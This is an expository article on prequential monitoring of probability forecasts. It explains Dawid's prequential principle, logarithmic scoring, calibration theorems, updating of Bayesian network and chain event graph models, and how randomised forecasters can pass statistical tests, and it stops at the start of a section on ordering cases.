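# Prequential monitoring of probabilistic predictions

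## What prequential monitoring is

Prequential monitoring checks probability forecasts as the outcomes come in. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Once the outcome is known, whoever runs the check records a penalty, which is small if the forecast gave a high probability to what happened and large if it gave a low one. The forecaster then takes that day's weather into account when forecasting the next day, and the penalties are added up over time. If the total grows much faster than the forecasts implied it would, something is probably wrong with the forecasts. The same method works for a statistical model, as long as the model gives a probability for each observation before using it.

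The word "prequential" joins "predictive" and "sequential". The British statistician A. Philip Dawid set out the approach in 1984. In his conference tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, he traces it to a view of data as "just one darned thing after another".

### The loop

One round of forecast, outcome and update makes a *step*. A monitor goes through the same motions at every step:

1. Take the outcomes seen so far, and nothing later.
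2. From these, issue a probability for each value the next outcome could have.
3. Observe the next outcome.
4. Look up the probability $p$ that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and add the penalty $-\ln p$ to the running total.
5. Add the new outcome to the record and return to the second instruction.

The forecaster must commit to a forecast before the value is known, a condition Dawid sums up as "no peeping" in his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*.

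This example illustrates the loop over four days of weather, with a very simple forecaster taken from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). After $n$ days, of which $r$ were rainy, the forecaster gives a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ for rain on the next day.

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast of rain | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome | Penalty | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
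| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | rain | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | rain | 0.667 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 3/4 | dry | 0.250 | 1.386 | 2.485 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | rain | 0.600 | 0.511 | 2.996 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/20, and $-\ln(1/20)$ is 2.996, the same as the total penalty. This penalty always equals the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave, step by step, to the whole sequence.

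A total penalty of 2.996 can be judged only against a standard, and there are two to choose from. The first is the penalty to expect if the forecasts are right, which can be calculated from the forecasts themselves. The standardised score, or Z, measures how far the actual penalty is from that expectation. The second is the penalty of a *reference forecaster*, a rival set of forecasts for the same outcomes. A rival who said 1/2 every day would have a total penalty of 4 × 0.693 = 2.773, slightly less than the forecaster in the table, but a gap of 0.22 after four days is far too small to support any conclusion.

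Prequential monitoring checks whether a run of forecast probabilities is compatible with what happened. The check applies to the whole run because no single day can show that a 70 percent forecast of rain was wrong, even if that day is dry.

### Forecasts, penalties and calibration

A *probability forecast* gives a probability for each possible value of the next outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A *forecasting system* is any rule that turns past data into such a forecast. Dawid's slides include human forecasters with no explicit method, fully specified probability models that forecast by conditioning on the past, and models with unknown parameters that are re-estimated at each step. A system could also switch each day to whichever model has done best so far. All of these are monitored in the same way, because under the prequential principle the assessment may use only the forecasts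 issued and the outcomes seen.

Each forecast is made one step ahead. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid said that the good properties of the theory seem to need this restriction. If each day's forecast is for the weather a week later, for example, the results start to depend on assumptions about how the data arise.

The penalty $-\ln p$ is the *logarithmic score*. It depends only on the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred, not on how it divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

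| Probability given to what happened | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |

Each tenfold drop in the probability assigned to the actual outcome adds 2.303 to the penalty. If a forecast assigns zero probability to something that then happens, the penalty is infinite, and the total stays infinite however good later forecasts are.

The logarithmic score gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their probabilities, whereas a penalty of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the observed outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. Under the penalty $1-p$, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a claim of certain rain has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.611, against 0.693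 for a stated 0.5 and 0.765 for a stated 0.9. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's own probabilities. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the Brier score, which is essentially a squared error. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) uses the logarithmic score for its monitors and describes each monitor as a measure of the "surprise" felt when the data arrive.

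*Calibration* is an older and more familiar test. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies against the forecast probabilities, and the points lie near the diagonal when calibration is good. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces a diagram from Dawid's work for a very well calibrated Chicago forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976.

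Good calibration does not make forecasts useful, however. As Dawid pointed out in the 1982 paper, someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0.3 every day. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 20 days, of which 18 are wet, and 0.15 on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's total logarithmic penalty is 61.1 and B's is 40.3. B's penalty is lower because B can tell wet days from dry ones, which calibration does not measure.

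### Learning from counts

Many of the models that people monitor deal in categories, and they usually update their forecasts by counting. The model begins with a *Dirichlet prior*, which is a set of positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, one for each category, that behave like counts of cases already observed. They need not be whole numbers. Write $\alpha$ for their sum, $n_k$ for the number of times category $k$ has occurred so far, and $n$ for the number of outcomes so far. The forecast for the next outcome is then

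$$P(\text{next outcome is } k) = \frac{\alpha_k + n_k}{\alpha + n}.$$

The rain forecaster above is the case with two categories and a prior count of 1 for each.

*stCEG* (Calley and Williamson, 2025), a paper on a software package, provides an example with three outcomes. It models homicides in London, beginning with the method of killing. The prior counts for the three methods are 46, 69 and 115, a total of 230, so the forecast for the first case is (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). The data contain 68, 86 and 245 cases. Adding these to the prior counts gives 114, 155 and 360, a total of 629, so the forecast for the next homicide is (0.18, 0.25, 0.57).

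Calley and Williamson make this update all at once. A monitor would make it 399 times, adding one case at a time and scoring the forecast for each case before adding that case. How far each case moves the forecast depends on the size of $\alpha$. If the first homicide falls in the third category, the forecast for that category goes from 0.500 to 116/231 = 0.502. A prior of (2, 3, 5) gives the same first forecast, but the same case would move it to 6/11 = 0.545. Two models with the same first forecast can therefore accumulate quite different penalties on later cases.

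### Two kinds of model

A single list of categories is easy to check. Statisticians developed most of these monitors for the harder job of checking a model with many parts and finding which part is at fault.

A *Bayesian network* is a directed graph of variables with no loops, in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues work with a network of 20 variables for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies, built with Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Three of its variables form a chain:

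Disease → LVH → LVH report

Left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH) is a thickening of the heart muscle that shows on an electrocardiogram, and the referring hospital reports by telephone whether it is present. An expert put the probability of LVH at 0.90 for pulmonary atresia with intact ventricular septum and at 0.05 or 0.10 for each of the other five diseases. The report is positive with probability 0.90 if LVH is present and 0.05 if it is absent. For a baby known to have pulmonary atresia, the network's probability of a positive report is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, and the penalty for a negative report would be 1.69.

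No arrow runs directly from disease to report, which amounts to assuming that once LVH is known, the disease has no further bearing on what the hospital reports. Data can contradict this assumption, just as they can contradict the numbers in the tables. Each row of a table is itself a small probability forecast, optionally with its own Dirichlet prior, so each row can have its own penalty total.

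An *event tree* uses branches to show the ways a case can unfold. In the homicide example, the tree splits by method of killing (blunt implement, knife or other sharp implement, physical assault), then by the victim's sex, then by whether the police solved the case. Each branching point is a *situation*. This tree has ten situations: the root, one after each of the three methods, and one after each of the six combinations of method and sex.

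Calley and Williamson assume that the probabilities for the victim's sex are the same after a blunt implement as after a knife. Those two situations therefore belong to the same *stage*, a set of situations with the same probabilities at the next branching. Situations in the same *position* must also have the same probabilities at all later branchings. The two situations share a position too, because the chance that the case is solved, given the victim's sex, is the same for both. If the police had solved a larger share of the knife killings of women than of the blunt-implement killings of women, the two situations would still be in the same stage but in different positions.

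Merging the situations in each position turns the tree into a *chain event graph*. Here, ten situations become seven positions. *Structural Learning of Simple Staged Trees* (2022) gives an example with four yes-or-no variables in which fifteen situations become eight positions.

The tree can also represent asymmetric processes. It can leave out a branch that makes no sense, such as a second operation for a patient who died during the first. It can let a variable matter in one part of the tree and not in another, which an ordinary Bayesian network cannot show in its graph.

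### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of meetings that Dawid described to Vovk and Shafer. From about the early 1970s, senior physicians at the Royal College of Physicians met twice a year with statisticians from University College London. When they discussed probabilistic predictions, Dawid began to wonder when such predictions made sense and how to test them, which led to his 1982 paper on calibration. Meteorologists had already developed scoring rules and calibration checks for their own forecasts, and Dawid thought this work was more sensible than much of what statisticians were doing.

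Dawid (1984) then set out the general approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, published in the 150th anniversary issue of the Royal Statistical Society's journal. Dawid recalled that "nobody else cared" at the time. Shafer remembered colleagues asking how the approach could be fundamental when observations in most of statistics come in batches.

Prequential monitoring found a practical use in expert systems, computer programs that give reasoned guidance on a narrow problem. These relied heavily on probabilities elicited from specialists, which needed checking as patients came through. Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this in 1993 with 168 babies referred to Great Ormond Street, using separate monitors for parts of the network and for the whole. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2019) extended the monitors to chain event graphs, a class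 of model that Smith and Anderson introduced in 2008, and tried them on a New Zealand study of children's hospital admissions and a model of radicalisation in prisons.

### How it differs from checking the fit

Statisticians more often judge a model by how well it fits the data that produced it, which makes the model look better than it should. Three of the four days of weather were wet, so the best-fitting constant probability of rain is 3/4. Scoring the same four days with that probability gives 3 × 0.288 + 1.386 = 2.249, well below the 2.996 of the forecaster who had to commit each day in advance. But nobody could have known on the first morning to use 3/4, because it was calculated from all four days, so each day's weather helped to set its own forecast. Dawid's tutorial calls the resulting optimism "substitution bias".

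Cross-validation removes the direct form of this bias by holding out some observations, fitting the model to the rest and scoring it on those held out. Monday's rain no longer contributes to Monday's forecast. But it does contribute to Tuesday's forecast, and on another pass Tuesday's rain contributes to Monday's, so the errors still depend on one another. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, a prequential check differs in that the future never helps to predict the past and each outcome is predicted exactly once.

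An analyst can fit a model to last year's records, use it to forecast this year's cases one by one, and monitor the penalties, with or without updating the model further. But if the analyst runs the fitted model back over last year's records, the total penalty is not a prequential score, because those outcomes had already shaped the forecasts.

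## Why only the forecasts issued and the outcomes count

Dawid's prequential principle limits the evidence for judging a run of forecasts to the probabilities issued and the outcomes that followed. Dawid writes in his lecture slides that the assessment of a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered" for the observed outcomes, and not on how the system might have behaved had the outcomes been different. Dawid and Vovk (1999) call this the *weak prequential principle* in *Prequential probability*. Some ordinary statistical checks violate it.

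### Same record, different plans

In the previous section's example, the weather over four days was rain, rain, dry, rain, and the forecaster who counted rainy days gave rain probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. Suppose a second forecaster had written down those four numbers beforehand and would have issued them whatever the weather did. If the first day had been dry, the counting forecaster would have said 1/3 for the second day, while the second forecaster would still have said 2/3. But the first day was wet, and the two records are identical, so the weak principle requires the same verdict for both forecasters.

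A plan that gives a forecast for every possible past amounts to a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. The counting forecaster and the reader have different joint distributions that give the same forecasts along the sequence of weather that occurred.

Dawid and Vovk describe two checks that can give different results for such forecasters. One compares the frequency of rain with the *marginal probabilities*, the probability of rain on each day as it stood before the run began. For the counting forecaster, this is 1/2 on all four days, because the rule treats wet and dry weather alike. For the reader, the marginal probabilities are those on the sheet, which average 0.63. It rained on three of the four days, so the gap is 0.25 for the counting forecaster and 0.12 for the reader.

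This check can also reject a correct model. The counting rule is correct if it rains independently each day with the same unknown chance, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the weather works this way and the chance happens to be 0.3. The frequency of rain and the forecasts both settle at 0.3, but the marginal probabilities stay at 1/2.

The other check is the *significance level*, which is the probability, under the forecaster's joint distribution, of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed. In Dawid and Vovk's example the outcomes are numbers, and every observed value is 4. In one model, each value is half the previous one plus random noise; in the other, all values after the first are independent, with mean 2. Half of 4 is 2, so the two models issue the same forecasts throughout. In the table, N(2, 1) stands for a normal distribution with mean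 2 and variance 1.

| | Half the previous value plus noise | Independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the first value | N(0, 4/3) | N(0, 4/3) |
| Forecast for each later value | N(2, 1) | N(2, 1) |
| Distribution of a later value, as seen before the run | N(0, 4/3) | N(2, 1) |
| Significance level when the last value is 4 | 0.00027 | 0.023 |

The forecasts and outcomes are the same, but one significance level is about 85 times the other. The difference comes entirely from what the models would have forecast after values that never occurred.

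### The strong principle

Both models give nearly the same result when the test uses the total of all the values instead of the last one, even though the weak principle seems to rule out every significance level as a statement about data that might have occurred. After 25 values the total is 100, which is 10.28 standard deviations above its expected value under the first model and 10.33 above it under the second. The gap between these two figures shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The outcomes and the issued forecasts are enough to calculate the second figure. The 25 differences between the outcome and the forecast mean add up to 52, the forecast variances add up to 25.33, and 52 divided by the square root of 25.33 is 10.33.

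Suppose the forecasts are right, meaning that they and the outcomes come from the same joint distribution. Dawid and Vovk's *strong prequential principle* requires that the criterion's behaviour (how often it exceeds 2, for example) then not depend on which joint distribution that is, at least in the limit of a long run. The checker can then use a significance level without knowing the joint distribution. The version in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* requires this only within a specified class of distributions.

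The condition can also be pictured with a forecaster who issues a probability at each step, by any method, and a next outcome that is then drawn at random with exactly that probability. Dawid and Vovk call this collusion between the forecaster and Nature, their name for whatever produces the outcomes. A criterion satisfies the strong principle if it behaves the same way under collusion whatever method the forecaster uses.

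It is easy to see why sums of forecast errors pass. Write $x_i = 1$ if day $i$ is wet and $x_i = 0$ if it is dry, and let $p_i$ be the forecast of rain. Under collusion the difference $x_i - p_i$ has expected value

$$p_i(1-p_i) + (1-p_i)(0-p_i) = 0,$$

whatever happened earlier and however the forecaster arrived at $p_i$. Its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which also needs only the forecast. For almost any joint distribution, the sum of the differences divided by the square root of the summed variances comes close to a standard normal distribution, and the standardised score relies on the same kind of result. The difference between an outcome and its marginal probability has no such property, because its expected value is zero only from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen any of the run.

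The same reasoning covers a forecaster who also looks at temperatures or uses a random device to choose the forecast, but it does not cover a test that uses the forecasts out of order. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen describe a process in which the correct probability of a 1 is 2/3 after a 1 and 1/3 after a 0. Each forecast reveals the previous outcome. A test given all the forecasts at the start can therefore be used to compute every outcome, and it may reject perfect forecasts because the outcomes match the list too well.

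### Why a check should not need a plan

The main argument for the weak principle is that many forecasters have no joint distribution. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a weather forecaster, who may produce each day's probability of rain only when it is due. A complete plan for 30 days would need a forecast for every possible history of wet and dry days, or 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 1,073,741,823 forecasts, of which the forecaster issues 30. Even that plan would leave out temperatures, satellite pictures and advances in meteorology. Joseph Kadane raised this difficulty in a comment on Dawid's 1982 paper, arguing that a forecaster with a full distribution would have to anticipate every future discovery and state in advance how much it would matter.

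Vovk and Shen describe what a checker would have to do to extract the missing forecasts. The checker would wait for the forecast for the first day, replace the actual weather with the weather in the imagined history, let the forecaster carry on from there, and repeat this every day. Vovk and Shen consider this approach philosophically questionable, but a check based on marginal probabilities depends on what the forecaster would have predicted in such imagined histories.

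Scientific research has the same problem. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) describes a team that designs its second experiment only after seeing the result of the first. If that result had been different, the team might have measured something else. No distribution exists for the whole programme, but each experiment had a forecast before its outcome, so the prequential principle allows a single test of both. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) extends the idea to forecasters who give only ranges of probabilities. Calculating the exact probability such a forecaster gave to the observed path generally requires assessments for situations that never arose, but the assessments for situations that did arise are enough to calculate a bound.

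The principle makes the checker ignore some things that may be worth knowing. Suppose an engineer reads a forecasting program and finds that it would give rain a probability of zero after ten dry days in a row. That is a good reason to repair the program, even if such a dry spell has never occurred. The principle allows the repair but excludes the fault from the verdict on the forecasts issued so far.

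Dawid told Vovk and Shafer in 2023 that the prequential principle was "rather vague" and more of a "meta-principle". He thought it hardly counted as a principle in the game-theoretic approach to probability, where a sceptic bets against the forecaster at the forecast odds, because there is no way to avoid following it there.

### Significance tests and the likelihood principle

In ordinary significance testing, the weak principle allows the checker to report the value of a test statistic calculated only from the forecasts issued and the outcomes, but not a significance level that depends on anything else. The strong principle identifies the tests for which that dependence becomes negligible.

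A significance level can also depend on the checker's plans. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day for twelve days, and nine days are wet and three are dry, including the last. If the checker planned to watch for twelve days, the level is the probability of nine or more wet days in twelve, which is 299/4096 = 0.073. If the checker planned to stop at the third dry day, the level is the probability that the third dry day comes on day twelve or later, which is 67/2048 = 0.033. A checker who rejects below 0.05 would reject the forecasts only under the second plan. The total penalty is 12 × 0.693 = 8.32 under both plans. For plans like these, the difference in levels shrinks over a long run, but a checker who stops as soon as the result looks bad needs other methods.

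The *likelihood principle* also makes the plan irrelevant here. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of an unknown parameter. Under the principle, two experiments provide the same evidence about the parameter if their likelihoods are proportional at every value of it (Shaw, 2022, *Statistical Inference Lecture One*). If $\theta$ is the chance of rain, the likelihood is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second, so the evidence about $\theta$ is the same.

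The likelihood principle, however, concerns a parameter within a model that the analyst has assumed, while the prequential principle concerns forecasts and needs no model. The logarithmic score connects them, because the difference between two forecasters' total penalties is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Dawid points out in his slides that this makes likelihood useful even when neither model is true.

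The likelihood principle and the weak prequential principle differ over calibration. Suppose two days are both wet. One forecaster gave rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gave 0.25 and 1. Both forecasters have a likelihood of 0.25, the product of their two probabilities. But the number of wet days exceeded the forecast total by 1 for the first forecaster and by 0.75 for the second, and the weak principle lets a checker take this difference into account. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues more generally that good prequential calibration does not commit anyone to likelihood-based inference, or even to a coherent joint distribution. Dawid (1991), in *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference*, argued that methods respecting either principle will typically also have a repeated-sampling justification when there are enough data.

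### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Calibration satisfies the strong principle because of a theorem Dawid proved in 1982. The theorem concerns a *coherent* forecaster, whose probabilities all fit into a single joint distribution, so no combination of bets at the forecaster's odds can guarantee the forecaster a loss.

The checker selects some of the days for a test. The decision to include a day may use anything known the day before, including the forecast itself, but nothing later. After $k$ selected days, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the proportion that were wet and $\bar{p}_k$ the average forecast of rain for them. If the selection never runs out of days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the event that

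$$\bar{x}_k - \bar{p}_k \to 0.$$

The proof starts with the difference between outcome and forecast on each selected day, divided by that day's place in the selection (by 1 for the first selected day, by 2 for the second, and so on). Given the past, each of these terms has expected value zero, and the $k$-th has variance at most $1/(4k^2)$. The variances add up to at most $\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41, however long the run. A standard theorem then implies that the sum of the terms converges with probability 1, so the plain average of the differences goes to zero.

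The checker has to select each day before knowing whether it will rain. Otherwise they could pick only the dry days and make $\bar{x}_k$ equal to zero. Any selection rule that meets this requirement is allowed. Selecting the days with forecasts near 30 percent gives the usual calibration check. In his slides, Dawid suggests a more specific rule that selects days that follow two rainy days in a row and have a forecast below 0.5.

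Such rules can find faults that the usual check misses. Suppose rain follows a wet day 80 percent of the time and a dry day 20 percent of the time. In the long run, half of all days are wet, so the counting forecaster's probabilities settle near 0.5 and overall calibration looks excellent. But on days that follow a wet day, the forecast is still about 0.5, while it rains 80 percent of the time. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) gives an extreme case in which a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall even though the outcomes alternate strictly between 0 and 1.

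### Calibrated forecasts must converge

A forecaster can be calibrated and still miss something obvious, so Dawid required forecasts to agree with outcomes under every selection rule that a computer program could carry out. He calls this *computable calibration*. In 1985 he proved that if two computable sequences of forecasts are both computably calibrated for the same outcomes, the difference between them tends to zero.

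To see why, suppose one forecaster's probability of rain exceeded the other's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program can compute both forecasts the day before, so it can select those days. The long-run frequency of rain on the selected days would have to match both average forecasts, which is impossible because the averages differ by at least 0.1.

This helps with forecaster A from the previous section, who was calibrated just by announcing 0.3, the long-run frequency of rain, every day. If we select the 20 days on which forecaster B said 0.9, A's average forecast is still 0.3, although it rained on 18 of them.

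The selection is fair to A only if A had access to what B knew. If B used satellite pictures that A never saw, A may have done as well as anyone could without them. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, accepts that the probabilities on which calibrated forecasters must agree depend on the information they use. With enough information, the right forecasts might all be 0 or 1, even though 0.3 is still right for someone who knows less.

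The convergence theorem also has limited practical use. It concerns infinite runs, and Dawid admits that a definitive test of this kind would typically need infinitely many observations. No general procedure can compute the agreed probabilities for a given sequence of outcomes. These probabilities may not even exist for some sequences, because it is possible that no computable forecasts are calibrated, as Mark Schervish showed in 1985.

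### A forecaster who cannot doubt the forecasts

Dawid saw his calibration theorem as a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose a forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature every day, a value the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. If the forecaster is coherent and learns each day's result, then under the forecaster's distribution the temperature exceeds each median with probability 1/2, independently of the other days. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. Under that distribution, the probability of a count that high was about 6 in 10 billion. Yet the probability that the temperature exceeds the next median is still 1/2, because the first 100 results don't affect it. A forecaster who raises the medians because of the bad record is abandoning the original distribution, and is therefore incoherent.

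Dawid found this hard to accept. He held that nobody should give probability zero to something that could really happen, and miscalibration obviously can. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions like statistical software, using them while they work and changing them when they fail. He admitted that changing them this way breaks the rules of coherence and is not guaranteed to give better results.

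The theorem did not trouble Kadane, who replied that coherence requires only that beliefs fit together. A person who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane saw nothing unreasonable in expecting to be calibrated in the infinitely distant future, and asked what finite run of results should persuade him that he was not. *The calibration question* gives another subjectivist response, that a forecaster may attribute bad results to luck but must weigh that explanation against the possibility of not knowing enough.

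Dawid had left open whether a distribution could take account of its own past errors and so be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. For any coherent forecaster, he described weather that depends on the forecast $p$ in such a way that the probability of rain never equals $p$. If $p$ is at most 1/2, it rains with probability $p + 1/2$, and otherwise with probability $1 - p$. It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast and on 10 percent of the days with a 90 percent forecast.

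Real weather does not respond to forecasts, so Oakes's result is no reason to expect failure, but it does mean that no choice of prior can make outside checks unnecessary. Kadane's question about finite runs is harder to answer because the theorem gives no threshold for concern. A monitor must base its threshold on the size of the errors expected in a run of that length.

### Passing the tests without knowing anything

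For any forecaster who announces definite probabilities, Oakes's construction gives weather for which the forecasts are miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between nearby probabilities. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extended the result from calibration to any given set of statistical tests.

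For example, suppose a test keeps a running total, where $p$ is the forecast probability of rain and $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The test adds $x - p$ on days when the forecast is below 1/2 and $p - x$ on other days, so the total climbs if low forecasts are too low and high ones too high. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise, any definite forecast adds at least 0.5 a day, or at least 500 in 1,000 days.

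Now suppose the weather is settled each day before the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.501. Whether the day is wet or dry, the test adds 0.501 or −0.499 with equal probability, for an average of 0.001. Over 1,000 days the expected total is 1, with chance variation of about 16 either way, so the forecaster passes despite having learned nothing about the weather.

Vovk and Shafer prove that a forecaster can pass tests in general by randomising. They treat each test as a betting strategy and combine the tests into one by taking a weighted average, which grows without limit if any single test does. The forecaster knows the combined test before each step and, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, can randomise the forecast so that the test's expected gain is as small as the forecaster likes, whatever the outcome. Averaging makes a battery of very many tests slow to respond to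 a fault that only one of them detects. If the test responds continuously to the forecast, with no jump at a value such as 1/2, the forecaster can pass without randomising.

Passing a battery of tests is therefore not evidence that the forecaster has found a true model. Vovk and Shafer suggest that such forecasts might be better described as "descriptions of the past" than as predictions. But a model that someone fully specified before seeing any outcomes cannot adjust to the tests as it goes along, and the data can refute it.

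The result is especially awkward for the weak principle. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, note that ignorant experts can manipulate tests that use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes. They construct a test that nobody can manipulate, but it must use other information as well, which the principle forbids. Others have looked for limits on manipulation while keeping to the principle. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can reliably pass only by solving computationally difficult problems. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a prequential test can separate informed from uninformed experts if it admits only theories in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, although it needs an infinite sequence of outcomes.

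The danger is greatest when the forecaster knows the monitor's tests and tunes the forecasts to pass them. Comparing the forecasts with those of a reference forecaster gives some protection. Over the 100 days that A and B forecast, the coin-tossing forecaster would have a total penalty of about 69.3, worse even than A's 61.1. But the protection is lost if the forecaster sees the reference forecasts first, because copying them is enough to match their score.

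## Setting up the forecasts before the first outcome

The monitoring result depends on how the model forecasts, whether it keeps learning, the order of the cases, the treatment of missing and late outcomes, and the reference forecaster. It is safer to write all of these down before the first outcome arrives, because anyone who settles them after seeing the outcomes can try several versions and keep the one they like. A forecaster who knows the tests can tune the forecasts to pass them, and the person running the monitor can do much the same without meaning to.

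### Plugging in an estimate or averaging

Most models have unknown parameters, such as the chance that a treatment succeeds. Dawid distinguishes two ways of forecasting with such models. A *plug-in* system estimates the parameters from the data so far and forecasts as if the estimates were the true values. A *Bayesian* system starts with a prior distribution for the parameters, updates it to a posterior distribution as data arrive, and averages the forecasts over the posterior.

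A plug-in system that uses maximum likelihood, the most familiar estimate, can incur an infinite logarithmic penalty on its second forecast. After one success in one trial, the estimated chance of success is 1, so the system forecasts another success with certainty, and the penalty is infinite if the next trial fails. A Bayesian system with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior (a Dirichlet prior with half a count for each of the two categories) forecasts success with probability (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. The penalty for a failure is then 1.386.

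For a single yes-or-no outcome, a plug-in system could avoid the problem by using the posterior mean as its estimate, which gives exactly the Bayesian forecast. The two methods differ more when the outcomes are measurements. Suppose a model assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. After $n$ outcomes with average $m$, the plug-in forecast is N($m$, 1). With a very vague prior, the Bayesian forecast is N($m$, 1 + 1/$n$), which is slightly wider because $m$ may be wrong. Compared with someone who knows the true mean and also forecasts with variance 1, the expected extra penalty at the next step is

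$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n} \text{ (plug-in)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ (Bayesian)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance. If the true variance is 1, as the model assumes, these add up to 3.74 and 3.45 over 1,000 outcomes, leaving out the first. If the true variance is 4, the plug-in system loses 14.97 and the Bayesian system still loses 3.45.

Dawid calls a system *prequentially efficient* for a model if no rival can beat it by an ever-growing margin. Let $L_n(P)$ be the total penalty of system $P$ after $n$ outcomes. Then $P$ is efficient if, for any other system $Q$, the difference $L_n(P) - L_n(Q)$ stays bounded above as $n$ grows, with probability 1 under almost every value of the parameters. A Bayesian system is efficient if its prior density is positive everywhere. So is a plug-in system that uses a statistically efficient estimate, as long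 as it avoids early forecasts of zero. In the example, the expected gap between the two systems never exceeds 0.5 when the variance is 1. But efficiency assumes that the data come from the model, and when the variance is 4, the gap grows without limit.

There is also a case for averaging when outcomes are few. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes that the Bayesian forecast has the lowest possible average risk over the prior, and that for some priors it dominates sensible plug-in forecasts. The main argument for plug-in forecasts is that they are easier to compute.

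### How strong a prior, and whether to keep learning

A prior needs a strength as well as a first forecast. Spiegelhalter and colleagues derived the strength from the ranges their expert gave. For babies with persistent foetal circulation, the expert put the probability of LVH (thickening of the heart muscle) at 0.10, with a range of 0.05 to 0.20. If that range covers one standard error on either side, the standard error is 0.075, and the matching Beta prior has counts of 1.5 for LVH and 13.5 for no LVH. The expert also gave a range of 0.70 to 0.99 for the probability of *no* LVH, which implies counts of only 0.33 and 2.95. The team chose this weaker prior so that data could correct the expert quickly. If the first such baby had LVH, the forecast would rise from 0.10 to 0.31 under the weaker prior, but only to 0.16 under the stronger one.

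The parameters can be updated during monitoring or stay fixed at their starting values. Suppose a surgeon puts the chance of a complication at 0.2, with prior counts of 2 operations with complications and 8 without, but complications follow 25 of the first 50 operations and 25 of the next 50. If each outcome is added to the counts, the forecast rises to 0.45 after 50 operations and about 0.47 after 100, while the fixed forecast stays at 0.2.

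| Forecaster | Penalty, first 50 | Penalty, next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 0.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Starts at 0.2 and learns | 37.4 | 35.1 |
| Always says 0.5 | 34.7 | 34.7 |

The frozen version tests the surgeon's number, and the evidence against that number keeps growing, while the learning version tests whether the model can forecast well after adapting. In the second 50 operations, the learning version's forecasts are almost as good as a constant 0.5, so someone who checked only those operations would not know that the surgeon had been wrong.

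Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter (1993), in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems*, hold that the initial specifications need monitoring even if the parameters can adapt. In the heart-disease network, learning began to help after about 25 cases. Running the monitor both with and without learning takes little effort, but if the model in use is frozen, the frozen monitor describes the forecasts people receive.

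### Choosing an order when time gives none

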